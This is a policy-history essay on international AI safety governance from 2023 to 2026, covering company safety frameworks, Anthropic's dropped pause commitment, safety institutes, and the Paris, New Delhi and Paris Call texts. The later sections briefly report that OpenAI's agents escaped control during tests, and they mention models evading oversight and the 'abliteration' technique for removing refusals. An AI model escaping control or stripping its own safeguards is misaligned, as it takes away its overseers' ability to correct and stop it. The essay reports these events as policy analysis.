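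The study judged only what companies had written, which can differ greatly from what they do. xAI's draft framework, for example, contained specific thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. By then it had released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's limits on cybersecurity tests, though xAI may have had other reasons for removing the thresholds. It had also released Grok 4 without the usual document describing a model's test results, despite having committed to sharing such results.

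### Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause

Anthropic had the highest score in both assessments, and its framework had been a model for others. The company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it published a new version of the framework without that promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials did not finish before more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and some protections that future models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were probably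 beyond any one company.

Anthropic's other reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped and its rivals did not, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

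The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Stronger security against state hackers is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

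Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. But they also thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse. Many outsiders were harsher and considered the commitment broken, according to Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

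It is less clear that Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments. The 16 companies had reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why, and Anthropic explained at length. But if an explanation is enough, any company can drop its promise not to deploy a dangerous model by giving public reasons, and every signatory could cite competitive pressure. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, to version 3.3.

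### How the frameworks entered law

Legislators have since made some of this compulsory. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can show compliance by signing a code of practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. For each systemic risk, they must define measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. This closely resembles the second Seoul promise, which did not require the levels to be measurable.

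California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. Williams and Freund count New York's RAISE Act as another law that built on company frameworks.

The Seoul summit deserves some of the credit. Legislators could have copied the idea from Anthropic's 2023 policy without the summit, but by 2025 a dozen companies had published frameworks, several of them because of the Paris deadline. That made it harder to argue that the requirement was impractical.

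These laws still let developers set their own thresholds. Fining a company for breaking its own framework could encourage it to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" to cover its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues considered it less comprehensive than the company's voluntary policy. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy.

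### The thresholds governments said they would develop

The ministers in Seoul planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They warned that a model might give terrorists meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The British government announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' statement was more cautious, expressing an "ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

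A threshold that governments could use would have to specify which harm it covers, how much risk is too much, how to measure a model's contribution to that risk, what the developer must do if the model exceeds the threshold, and who checks. According to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. The survey also warned that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, and so stay below the thresholds.

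To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose governments decide that no model may raise the yearly chance of an amateur carrying out a biological attack by more than one in 10,000. If 100 people a year would try, and each has a one in a million chance of succeeding without AI, the yearly risk starts at about one in 10,000. Suppose tests suggest that a new model would raise each person's chance to five in a million. The yearly risk would then be about five in 10,000, an increase of four in 10,000. The developer could release the model only with safeguards that removed at least three-quarters of that increase, and an outside body would have to confirm that they did.

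Nobody can estimate such figures with much confidence, so companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, not the probability of harm. These thresholds differ between companies. Anthropic's 2025 threshold, as quoted in METR's comparison, is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's is "meaningful" help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looks for extra expected harm "at severe scale".

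Testers could give one group of students access to the model, give another group only the internet, and compare their results on relevant tasks. But they must still decide how much better the first group has to do before the help is "significant" or "meaningful", so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

Governments have never agreed on a shared threshold for any of these risks. The Paris deadline passed without one, and in July 2026 the UN's scientific panel found that leading developers were still setting their own. Lack of political will is part of the reason, but it is also technically hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic could not always tell, even with full access to its own models and thresholds it had written itself. To set a shared threshold, governments would need better tests than any company has yet produced, or would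 have to accept a crude threshold that sometimes stops a safe model.

### The network of safety institutes

The AI safety institutes were supposed to produce better tests. In the statement annexed to the Seoul Declaration, leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to connect them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as members. Kenya joined without having signed the leaders' statement, and Germany and Italy, which had signed it, did not become separate members. Australia belonged for a year before it announced its own institute in November 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*.

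*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) covers the British, American and Japanese institutes. All three do research, help to write standards and bring governments and companies together, but their main work is testing advanced models. None has regulatory powers, so they cannot demand access to a model or block its release. The European member, the AI Office, does have such powers because it also enforces the AI Act. The British institute had about £100 million until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024–25 and about a dozen staff.

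The network completed its first joint test just before the San Francisco meeting. American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up, and its performance in several languages. The main finding was that small differences in method could change the results, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Two governments might therefore test the same model and reach different conclusions about it. None of the three subjects tested was among the dangers that ministers had described in Seoul. A further exercise in July 2025 came closer, covering how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for cybersecurity risks.

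Some researchers had hoped for much more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggested that the network could grow into an international agency that would monitor safeguards and eventually inspect data centres. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) proposed that the institutes help shape global safety standards, with one track for the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, another that included China, and a third open to everyone. The network has remained a forum for exchanging methods, and China is not a member.

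The network's largest members have also dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It kept the same ten members, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the network's purpose as advancing the science of measuring and evaluating AI, and presents public trust as a way to encourage adoption. The technical work changed less than the name, since testing methods had been one of the network's priorities from the start.

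By early 2026 the members had agreed on several basic points, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Testers should decide in advance what they want to find out, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report how uncertain the results are. They should also test models in different languages, because safeguards that work in one may fail in another.

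The members had not settled how to test whole AI systems rather than the models inside them, or how much to publish about dangerous capabilities. They also left open whether a test should be based on a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Without such an account, governments cannot turn a test score into the kind of threshold ministers promised in Seoul. Britain planned to produce more detailed guidance on testing later in 2026.

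## Paris 2025: the turn from safety, and whether it lasted

France named the third summit the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Some work from Seoul was still unfinished, including the proposals for risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready. The organisers focused the main programme on investment, jobs, culture and access to AI, and most discussion of the dangers of frontier models took place elsewhere in the city. The summit in India a year later kept this emphasis. In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, persuaded eight other governments to sign a text on testing frontier models and keeping them under control, but outside the summit series and without the United States or China.

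### A bigger summit with a different subject

The Paris summit had more than 1,000 guests from over 100 countries, whereas Bletchley's organisers had planned for about 100 guests. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS took the new name as the clearest sign of the turn from safety, since "action" in practice meant adopting AI. She thought the size of the event made agreement harder but suited France's aim of attracting investors.

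| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Main subjects | Misuse and loss of control of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Investment, work, culture, the environment and wider access to AI |
| Support for the main texts | 28 countries and the European Union | Ten countries and the European Union (leaders); 27 and the European Union (ministers) | 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission |
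| China | Signed | Attended but did not sign | Signed |
| United States and Britain | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Dangers of frontier models | "Catastrophic" harm from misuse or loss of control | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade oversight | No specific danger named |

The change had begun in Seoul. The texts from that summit on the Australian Government's website present innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety. Ministers also discussed computing power for small companies, workers' skills and AI's energy use. But the texts kept a detailed section on severe risks, which the Paris statement does not have.

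France set up separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, and innovation and culture. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* promised a week of demonstrations "in all fields", including 50 projects related to the UN's development goals, and a shift "from science fiction to reality". Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. The slogan was a dig at people who feared losing control of AI, a danger that France had acknowledged when it signed the Bletchley Declaration.

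The final text is called the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Its signatories set six priorities: access, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and international coordination. They said AI should be "safe", "open" and "inclusive", among other qualities. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not add to them. They did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's team had published less than two weeks earlier.

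The Paris summit's concrete measures dealt with problems other than safety. Nine governments, including those of France, Germany, India, Kenya and Chile, founded a platform for AI in the public interest, later known as Current AI, which started with about $400 million. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that eleven governments were behind it. Governments also planned a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and welcomed an observatory on energy with the International Energy Agency. France and two UN agencies launched a coalition on AI and the environment with 91 partners, 37 of them technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

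Published counts of the statement's signatories differ. The Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries and the two regional bodies. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries. It omits Cambodia, lists Estonia twice and adds international organisations, research institutes and a few others, such as the company Hugging Face. Both lists lack six of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

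China conceded less by signing the Paris statement than it had by signing at Bletchley. The statement named no dangers that Chinese developers would have to guard against, and it promoted help for developing countries, which was also the subject of China's resolution at the UN.

### What happened to the work left over from Seoul

| Work due by or continuing at the Paris summit | Outcome |
|---|---|
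| Full edition of the International AI Safety Report | Published in January 2025, but discussed only at the edge of the summit |
| Safety frameworks from the companies that signed in Seoul | Published by some companies, but left out of the main programme |
| Proposals for thresholds of severe risk | None agreed |
| Definition of the model capabilities that could pose severe risks | None agreed |
| Joint guidelines for testing models | Left to the network of safety institutes |
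| Innovation and inclusivity | Became the main subjects |

Companies and scientists finished most of the work they could do by themselves on time. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford welcomed new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and partly credited the summit deadline for them. Other companies were late or fell short of the pledge, and Mistral AI, the French developer that the summit promoted most, had not published a framework.

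The organisers did very little with this material. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who attended, describes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* how participating organisations hurriedly arranged sessions in hotels around Paris so that companies could present their frameworks. The scientific report was discussed in a back room. According to CSIS, companies used the main stage to launch products. Companies that had worked hard on their frameworks therefore got no more attention from governments than those that had ignored the deadline, so all of them had less reason to take the next one seriously.

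Governments did not agree in Paris on how to continue the work on thresholds they had promised in Seoul. Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* had suggested that they start modestly by agreeing that international thresholds were necessary, setting interim ones and taking further steps over the following months. Even the first of these would have maintained the Seoul commitment. Nobody could have expected finished thresholds after nine months, given how hard it is to measure the risks, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds at all.

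Some safety work continued around the summit. China presented a new association as its counterpart to the safety institutes, and France and India had also set up institutes. Wildeford was pleased but pointed out that all three were partnerships between existing organisations. The French and Indian institutes had no new resources, so they added little to what governments could find out about a model.

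### The investment and the vice-president's speech

Macron announced that investors had committed €109 billion to AI in France. The total got most of the attention, but it is hard to compare with other spending because the money would arrive over several years and the announcement left open how investors would spend it. Wildeford noted that the total included $20 billion from the Canadian investment firm Brookfield, and that the largest American cloud companies were spending about $100 billion a year. He still thought France had become a more serious competitor than he had expected.

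The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, then announced €200 billion in investment for Europe. A group of more than 60 companies and investors pledged three-quarters of this, and the Commission promised to add €50 billion. She said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in his first speech abroad that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He warned that hasty regulation could kill the new industry and criticised European laws on online platforms and data protection. He said the United States intended to keep its lead in AI and wanted to be other countries' preferred supplier, but would not work with authoritarian governments that used AI for censorship and surveillance. He left before von der Leyen spoke.

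Vance also argued that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. The suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI's founders had called for international oversight. But Wildeford replied that the big technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, found the worry about market power reasonable but doubted that the Trump administration would act on it. They pointed out that Vance had once called for Google to be broken up, but the government he now served was retreating from the competition policy he had admired.

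### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

A British spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on national security. Britain agreed with much of the text and signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

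This explanation fits Britain's record. Britain had started the summit series to discuss dangerous models, and days after the Paris summit it renamed its safety institute to emphasise security. Tasioulas and colleagues were less convinced and thought Britain wanted to stay close to the United States. That may also be true, because a government that agreed with most of a non-binding text could easily have signed it and published its reservations.

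The American government gave no official reason at the time for not signing the summit's final statement. According to CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral institutions and its passages on inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that they had insisted beforehand on a text with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the UN. If that is correct, they got only the first, because the final statement refers several times to the UN and the environment.

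The British and American objections therefore conflicted. More detail on security might have satisfied Britain, but it would not have removed what the Americans reportedly objected to. The organisers also had little time to rewrite the statement. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that a version for adoption was already circulating in Brussels on 7 February, three days before the summit opened.

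### Why the subject changed

Donald Trump's election and the release of DeepSeek's R1 model are popular explanations for the change of agenda, but they cannot explain it, because France had chosen to talk about something other than safety, or at least to stop putting it first, long before either event. In their declaration of 21 May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president of the United States, the leaders in Seoul already looked forward to "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". Trump won the election that November and took office on 20 January 2025, the day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1.

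The change of government in Washington explains much of what went wrong in Paris. The Biden administration had signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and would probably have been willing to sign another. It might also have pressed France to keep some of the work on thresholds. Under Trump, the United States, which had the most frontier developers, came to the summit opposed to new rules, and governments that wanted them had little prospect of American support.

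DeepSeek-R1 had a weaker effect. R1, which solved problems by working through them in steps, came close to the best American models at a reported fraction of the cost, and anyone could download it. Its release put pressure on American companies to cut their prices and made von der Leyen's claim that the lead in AI was still open easier to believe. The release was an equally good reason to discuss safety, because a capable model that anyone can download is harder to control. But the competitive lesson better suited European leaders, who had come to Paris to announce investments.

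French industrial policy better explains the agenda itself. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accused Macron of turning the event into a showcase for French technology companies and complained of endless promotion of Mistral. Macron boasted that France was back in the AI race. He also advertised the country's nuclear power stations to companies looking for electricity, adapting Trump's slogan about oil drilling to "plug, baby, plug".

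But industrial policy doesn't explain everything on the programme. Current AI and the coalition on the environment do little for French companies. France was also interested in a broad agenda before Mistral existed. The mandate it drew up with Canada for an expert panel in 2018 had already left out safety. French officials may have believed that these subjects deserved a summit more than the remote dangers discussed at Bletchley.

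All of this mattered more because the host was free to choose the subject. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) had examined that problem in detail. The policy memo has 30 authors, including Bengio, two Google DeepMind researchers and several Chinese experts, and draws on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. They wrote it before the Paris meeting, but it did not appear in a public repository of research papers until January 2026.

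The memo describes a series with no fixed membership, no permanent staff and no agreed way of choosing the next host. At first, this let each host act quickly and put its leader's prestige behind the event, which helped to obtain promises from other governments and from companies. The memo also warns that a host that set the agenda with little input from others might serve only its own national interests, and that the focus of the series could drift. Both warnings describe Paris well, but France had already published its tracks and the memo discusses them, so the warnings were only partly foresight.

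They regarded the French approach as an interesting way to involve more people, but feared that it would entangle the summits in arguments over matters such as social media. Their solution was to divide future summits in two:

- **Track 1** would deal only with the governance of advanced AI. A core group of perhaps 15 countries and the European Union would set its agenda, with leading companies taking part. China and the United States would both belong.
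- **Track 2** would cover the benefits of AI and its wider effects on society. The host would choose the subjects and could invite many more countries.

The previous, current and next hosts would plan the summits together. Core members would choose each host two years in advance, rotating between regions, and a small permanent team would track earlier promises.

These arrangements would have given the safety frameworks and the scientific report a place on the programme in Paris, but they might not have produced an agreement. Hosts would have kept the final say over what their summit delivered, and a hostile American government could have blocked progress in a small group as easily as in a large one. Velasco and her co-authors recognised that political will was a bigger problem than design. The countries that would have to adopt the reforms benefited from running a summit as they liked.

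The summit format allowed France to shift the focus away from safety, and France had economic and political reasons to do so. The new American government made that shift much harder to reverse.

### Two kinds of disappointment

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute had urged governments not to sign the statement. Its co-founder Max Tegmark said the summit should have turned the companies' voluntary commitments into requirements to test models before release and share the results, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*. That was a lot to ask, since neither Bletchley nor Seoul had come close to it. Wildeford made the fairer complaint that Paris took no steps on work governments had already agreed to do.

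Tasioulas and his two co-authors, all at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, approved of the change of subject. They thought earlier summits had paid too much attention to existential threats and preferred the Paris statement's emphasis on human rights, sustainability, inclusivity and the future of work. They too wrote of a missed opportunity, but they meant the leading democracies' failure to agree on a common approach to regulation. eTrade for all called the summit a success that had brought clarity to the debate.

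The summit's defenders are right that it broadened participation. African countries that had no part in Bletchley, including Senegal, Morocco and South Africa, signed the Paris statement, and some of Current AI's founders came from outside Europe and North America. Even Wildeford, who was glad that Britain and the United States had refused to sign, thought Current AI was clearly worthwhile.

The claim that Paris took present harms seriously is weaker. The unions and rights groups behind the open letter before Bletchley had wanted action on harms such as dismissal by algorithm. The Paris statement gave them observatories to study the job market and a promise to keep addressing risks to the reliability of information, but no new protection for dismissed workers. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose concern is advanced AI, found that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" at the event. The concerns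 of Bletchley's critics had moved to the centre of the agenda, but governments promised no more on them than they had on frontier AI.

Some European officials were so disappointed that they considered asking for the series to end. They told CSIS that governments could concentrate instead on the UN's digital compact, its planned scientific panel and GPAI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted to keep safety out of the next summit because he thought that combining extreme risks, economic growth and social justice in one meeting would produce weak results on all of them. He also thought a narrower process on security would have a better chance of American support.

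### New Delhi 2026

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It organised the agenda around people, planet and progress, and one of the seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed the closing declaration, which is voluntary and mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed it, giving India the broad agreement that France had failed to get.

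Leading developers made new pledges to share anonymised information on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and local settings. Both could help a country with as many languages as India, and better testing has some bearing on safety, because safeguards that work in English may fail in Hindi. Unlike the Seoul pledges, neither commits a company to set a risk threshold or hold back a dangerous model.

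Wildeford had expected India to follow the French approach, and it largely did, though India's text, unlike France's, did not drive away the Americans. Governments again did not agree on shared limits based on the evidence in the International AI Safety Report.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Velasco and her colleagues had proposed that a core group of countries host the summits, and Switzerland was not among the members they suggested. Geneva does meet their criterion of a neutral venue, which they thought would make it easier for the major AI powers to take part.

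### How safety returned to Paris

Wildeford also predicted in February 2025 that the mood would change again by 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a major security incident involving a more powerful model might change it. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was such an incident, and by September governments were discussing loss of control at the UN Security Council.

European governments also worried that summer about losing access to advanced AI. After the Trump administration intervened over access to Anthropic's models, Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, told SecurityWeek that Europe, Canada and others would be extremely vulnerable if they were cut off. Macron therefore had two reasons to want a say over frontier models: their danger and France's dependence on them. But he moved cautiously, and France did not sign when leaders from more than 20 countries called on 21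 September for stronger human control of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

Seven weeks later France organised its own text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It came out of a meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, where Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, most of them by video. The Paris Call lists several earlier agreements as groundwork, apparently including the September appeal that France had not signed.

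### What the Paris Call contains

The signatories made commitments on evaluation, accountability and alerts, which the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out.

They will establish a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to cover models that help with cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, act against human intentions, or escape control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This would deal with a problem the safety institutes had found in 2024, that small differences in method could change a test's results. If testers published their methods and findings in the same form, outsiders could see why their results differed.

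The part on accountability has both the firmest and the loosest wording. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, at every stage of a model's life and with independent evaluation. This promise matters most in countries that already have such standards. In Britain, by contrast, companies still submit their models for testing voluntarily. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders, but did not promise to pass such a law.

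Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives testers limited access can continue to do so. They made a stronger promise to build in ways to stop models within their control, including during training and internal use. The Seoul commitments had not spelled this out, and its importance had become clear when OpenAI's agents escaped during tests.

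Developers were more guarded about open models. They acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but did not say how they would prevent it. No developer can shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded and altered. Several signatories, including Mistral and Hugging Face, publish or distribute open models.

Governments and companies said rapid warning systems were essential and recognised the value of describing incidents consistently and sharing information on serious ones promptly. They agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. Governments did commit to giving whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

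The Call is more detailed than the Seoul commitments on incidents, shutdown and whistleblowers, but it has no equivalent of the promise to set thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model. It also has no deadlines, no shared limit on risk and nobody to check whether signatories keep their word. Several companies had published their frameworks because of Seoul's deadline, so the lack of one here is a significant loss. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety centre CeSIA said the Call lacked teeth.

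### Who signed

Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, has nine of each:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

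The Dutch list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain to Stanciuc's countries and omits one of her companies, Sakana AI of Japan.

Britain said it had refused to sign the 2025 statement partly because the text was weak on security, and its signature here supports that explanation. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China. India and South Korea, the other two countries that had hosted AI summits, are also missing from the signatories, as are Germany, Italy and the European Union.

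Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral signed the Call. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies did not. Mistral's signature is perhaps the most interesting, given its missing safety framework. By signing, it again promised to disclose its models' known risks, this time at the invitation of France's president.

French policy had made room for frontier risks but kept the broader agenda of 2025, so Macron had not fully returned to the approach taken at Bletchley. The Call aims to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", so its signatories still regard safety partly as a way to get more people to use AI. The day after the meeting, Macron took part in a summit on childhood at the same forum, where participants promised that AI tools meant for children would be tested first, according to Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de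 Paris sur la Paix* (2026).

Britain wants to take international standards for AI to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would put them before the United States, China and India, none of which signed in Paris. Because the G20 works by consensus, any of these countries could also remove whatever it disliked.

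## Whether the early norm-building prepared the ground for the summits

Andrew Wyckoff, the former OECD official who criticised GPAI's design, also argues that the early work mattered. He writes for the Brookings Institution that G7 technology ministers meeting in Takamatsu, Japan, in 2016 were the first to propose international governance of AI. That meeting and others in 2017 led to the OECD AI Principles, which the G20 and GPAI then based their own work on. He regards the G7, the OECD, the safety institutes and the summits as one network that keeps work going when a group's presidency passes to another country.

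If he is right, the older bodies' wording, experts, tools and members should appear at the summits. They do, but mostly in the G7's work and smaller meetings of like-minded governments. The events of 2023 better explain what was new about Bletchley, including its subject, its speed and China's presence.

### Shared wording

At Bletchley, governments agreed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The OECD had used all three ideas in 2019, when it called for "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI" and a "human-centric approach". The Bletchley declaration also lists issues that governments need to address, such as fairness, accountability, and "transparency and explainability", which is the title of the third OECD principle. The signatories also wanted developers to consider safety "across the AI lifecycle", another term the OECD had used.

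The Bletchley Declaration refers four times to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" but does not name the OECD, GPAI or any other body. By 2023 this vocabulary was so common that the drafters could have taken it from the G20, UNESCO or their own national strategies. Its spread is a modest success for norm-building, but it does not show that anyone at Bletchley was working from the OECD's text.

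The Bletchley Declaration's passages on "frontier" models, "catastrophic" harm and "alignment with human intent" have no equivalent in the 2019 principles. On these subjects, the summit may have influenced the OECD, which added clauses on misuse and safe shutdown six months later. However, the OECD attributed the revision to developments in technology and policy, including generative AI, and did not mention the summit, so the resemblance does not establish influence.

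| Text | OECD | GPAI | Hiroshima process | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Not named | Not named | Not named, though "codes of conduct" appear | Only its development goals |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Named, and its updated principles welcomed | Named | Code of conduct supported | Named, along with a General Assembly resolution on AI |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Named, but not its principles | Not named in the text | Named | Named, along with UNESCO's recommendation |
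| Paris Call, 2026 | Not named | Not named | Named | Security Council meeting of September 2026 |

The older bodies got the most credit in Seoul. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders promised to work with the OECD and GPAI and welcomed the principles the OECD had updated 18 days earlier. But they also mentioned the UN, the G7, the G20 and the Council of Europe, and none of their plans depended on the OECD's text. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) presents their work on testing as a continuation of a more recent effort, Bletchley's session on safety testing.

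The Paris statement of February 2025 refers only to the "works" of the OECD, although Digital Watch lists both the OECD and GPAI (under its French initials, PMIA) as signatories. Even this recognition was missing from the Paris Call of November 2026. The Call, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, credits the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation, but not the OECD principles or GPAI. Yet it makes everyone in the AI ecosystem accountable "based on their role", which is close to the OECD's wording that AI actors are accountable "based on their roles". The OECD also gets some indirect credit, because the G7 built the Hiroshima principles on earlier international ones.

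### People who moved between the bodies

Yoshua Bengio is the clearest personal link. He and the roboticist Raja Chatila co-chaired GPAI's working group on responsible AI, according to their article for the OECD's website, *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on responsible AI*. The OECD's profile, *Yoshua Bengio*, also lists him as a member of its expert group on AI futures. He later chaired the scientific report that governments agreed to support at Bletchley, and then became a co-chair of the UN's panel. Mila, his institute in Montreal, kept a connection with GPAI through Catherine Régis, a law professor and Mila researcher who later became a co-chair of the same working group (Mila, *Interview with Catherine Régis*).

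Bengio had won the Turing Award before GPAI existed, which was reason enough for Britain to choose him, and there is no sign that his work for GPAI was why it did. GPAI did give him experience of running an international group of experts and dealing with the governments behind it. Allan Dafoe had argued in 2020 that such experience and contacts were more valuable than written findings.

Many of the other people who wrote about institutions for advanced AI in 2023 came from universities, research centres and AI companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed four possible bodies a few months before Bletchley. Its eleven authors included Bengio, Dafoe (who had moved to Google DeepMind) and the Oxford researchers Robert Trager and Duncan Snidal. Bengio, Trager, Snidal and Joslyn Barnhart later helped write the memo by Velasco and colleagues on the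 future of the summits. This group had prepared for the arguments of 2023, as Dafoe had hoped researchers would, but largely outside the OECD's committees.

OECD officials also attended the summits. Ulrik Knudsen, the deputy secretary-general, was at Bletchley, and a photograph in the Australian government's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) shows the secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, on stage in Paris. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) reports that the OECD, like the UN and the European Union, nominated experts for Bengio's report. The OECD was welcome at the summits, but its attendance is weak evidence that it influenced the agenda.

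### Tools the OECD supplied

The OECD's practical help is easier to document. Its definition of an AI system entered European law, and it runs the questionnaire through which companies report on the Hiroshima code. In 2023 it surveyed G7 members about generative AI to support the Hiroshima process. By then it had a classification scheme for AI systems and an observatory with more than 50,000 users a month, and it was starting to track AI incidents. The G7 has no permanent staff and would have found it hard to do this work itself.

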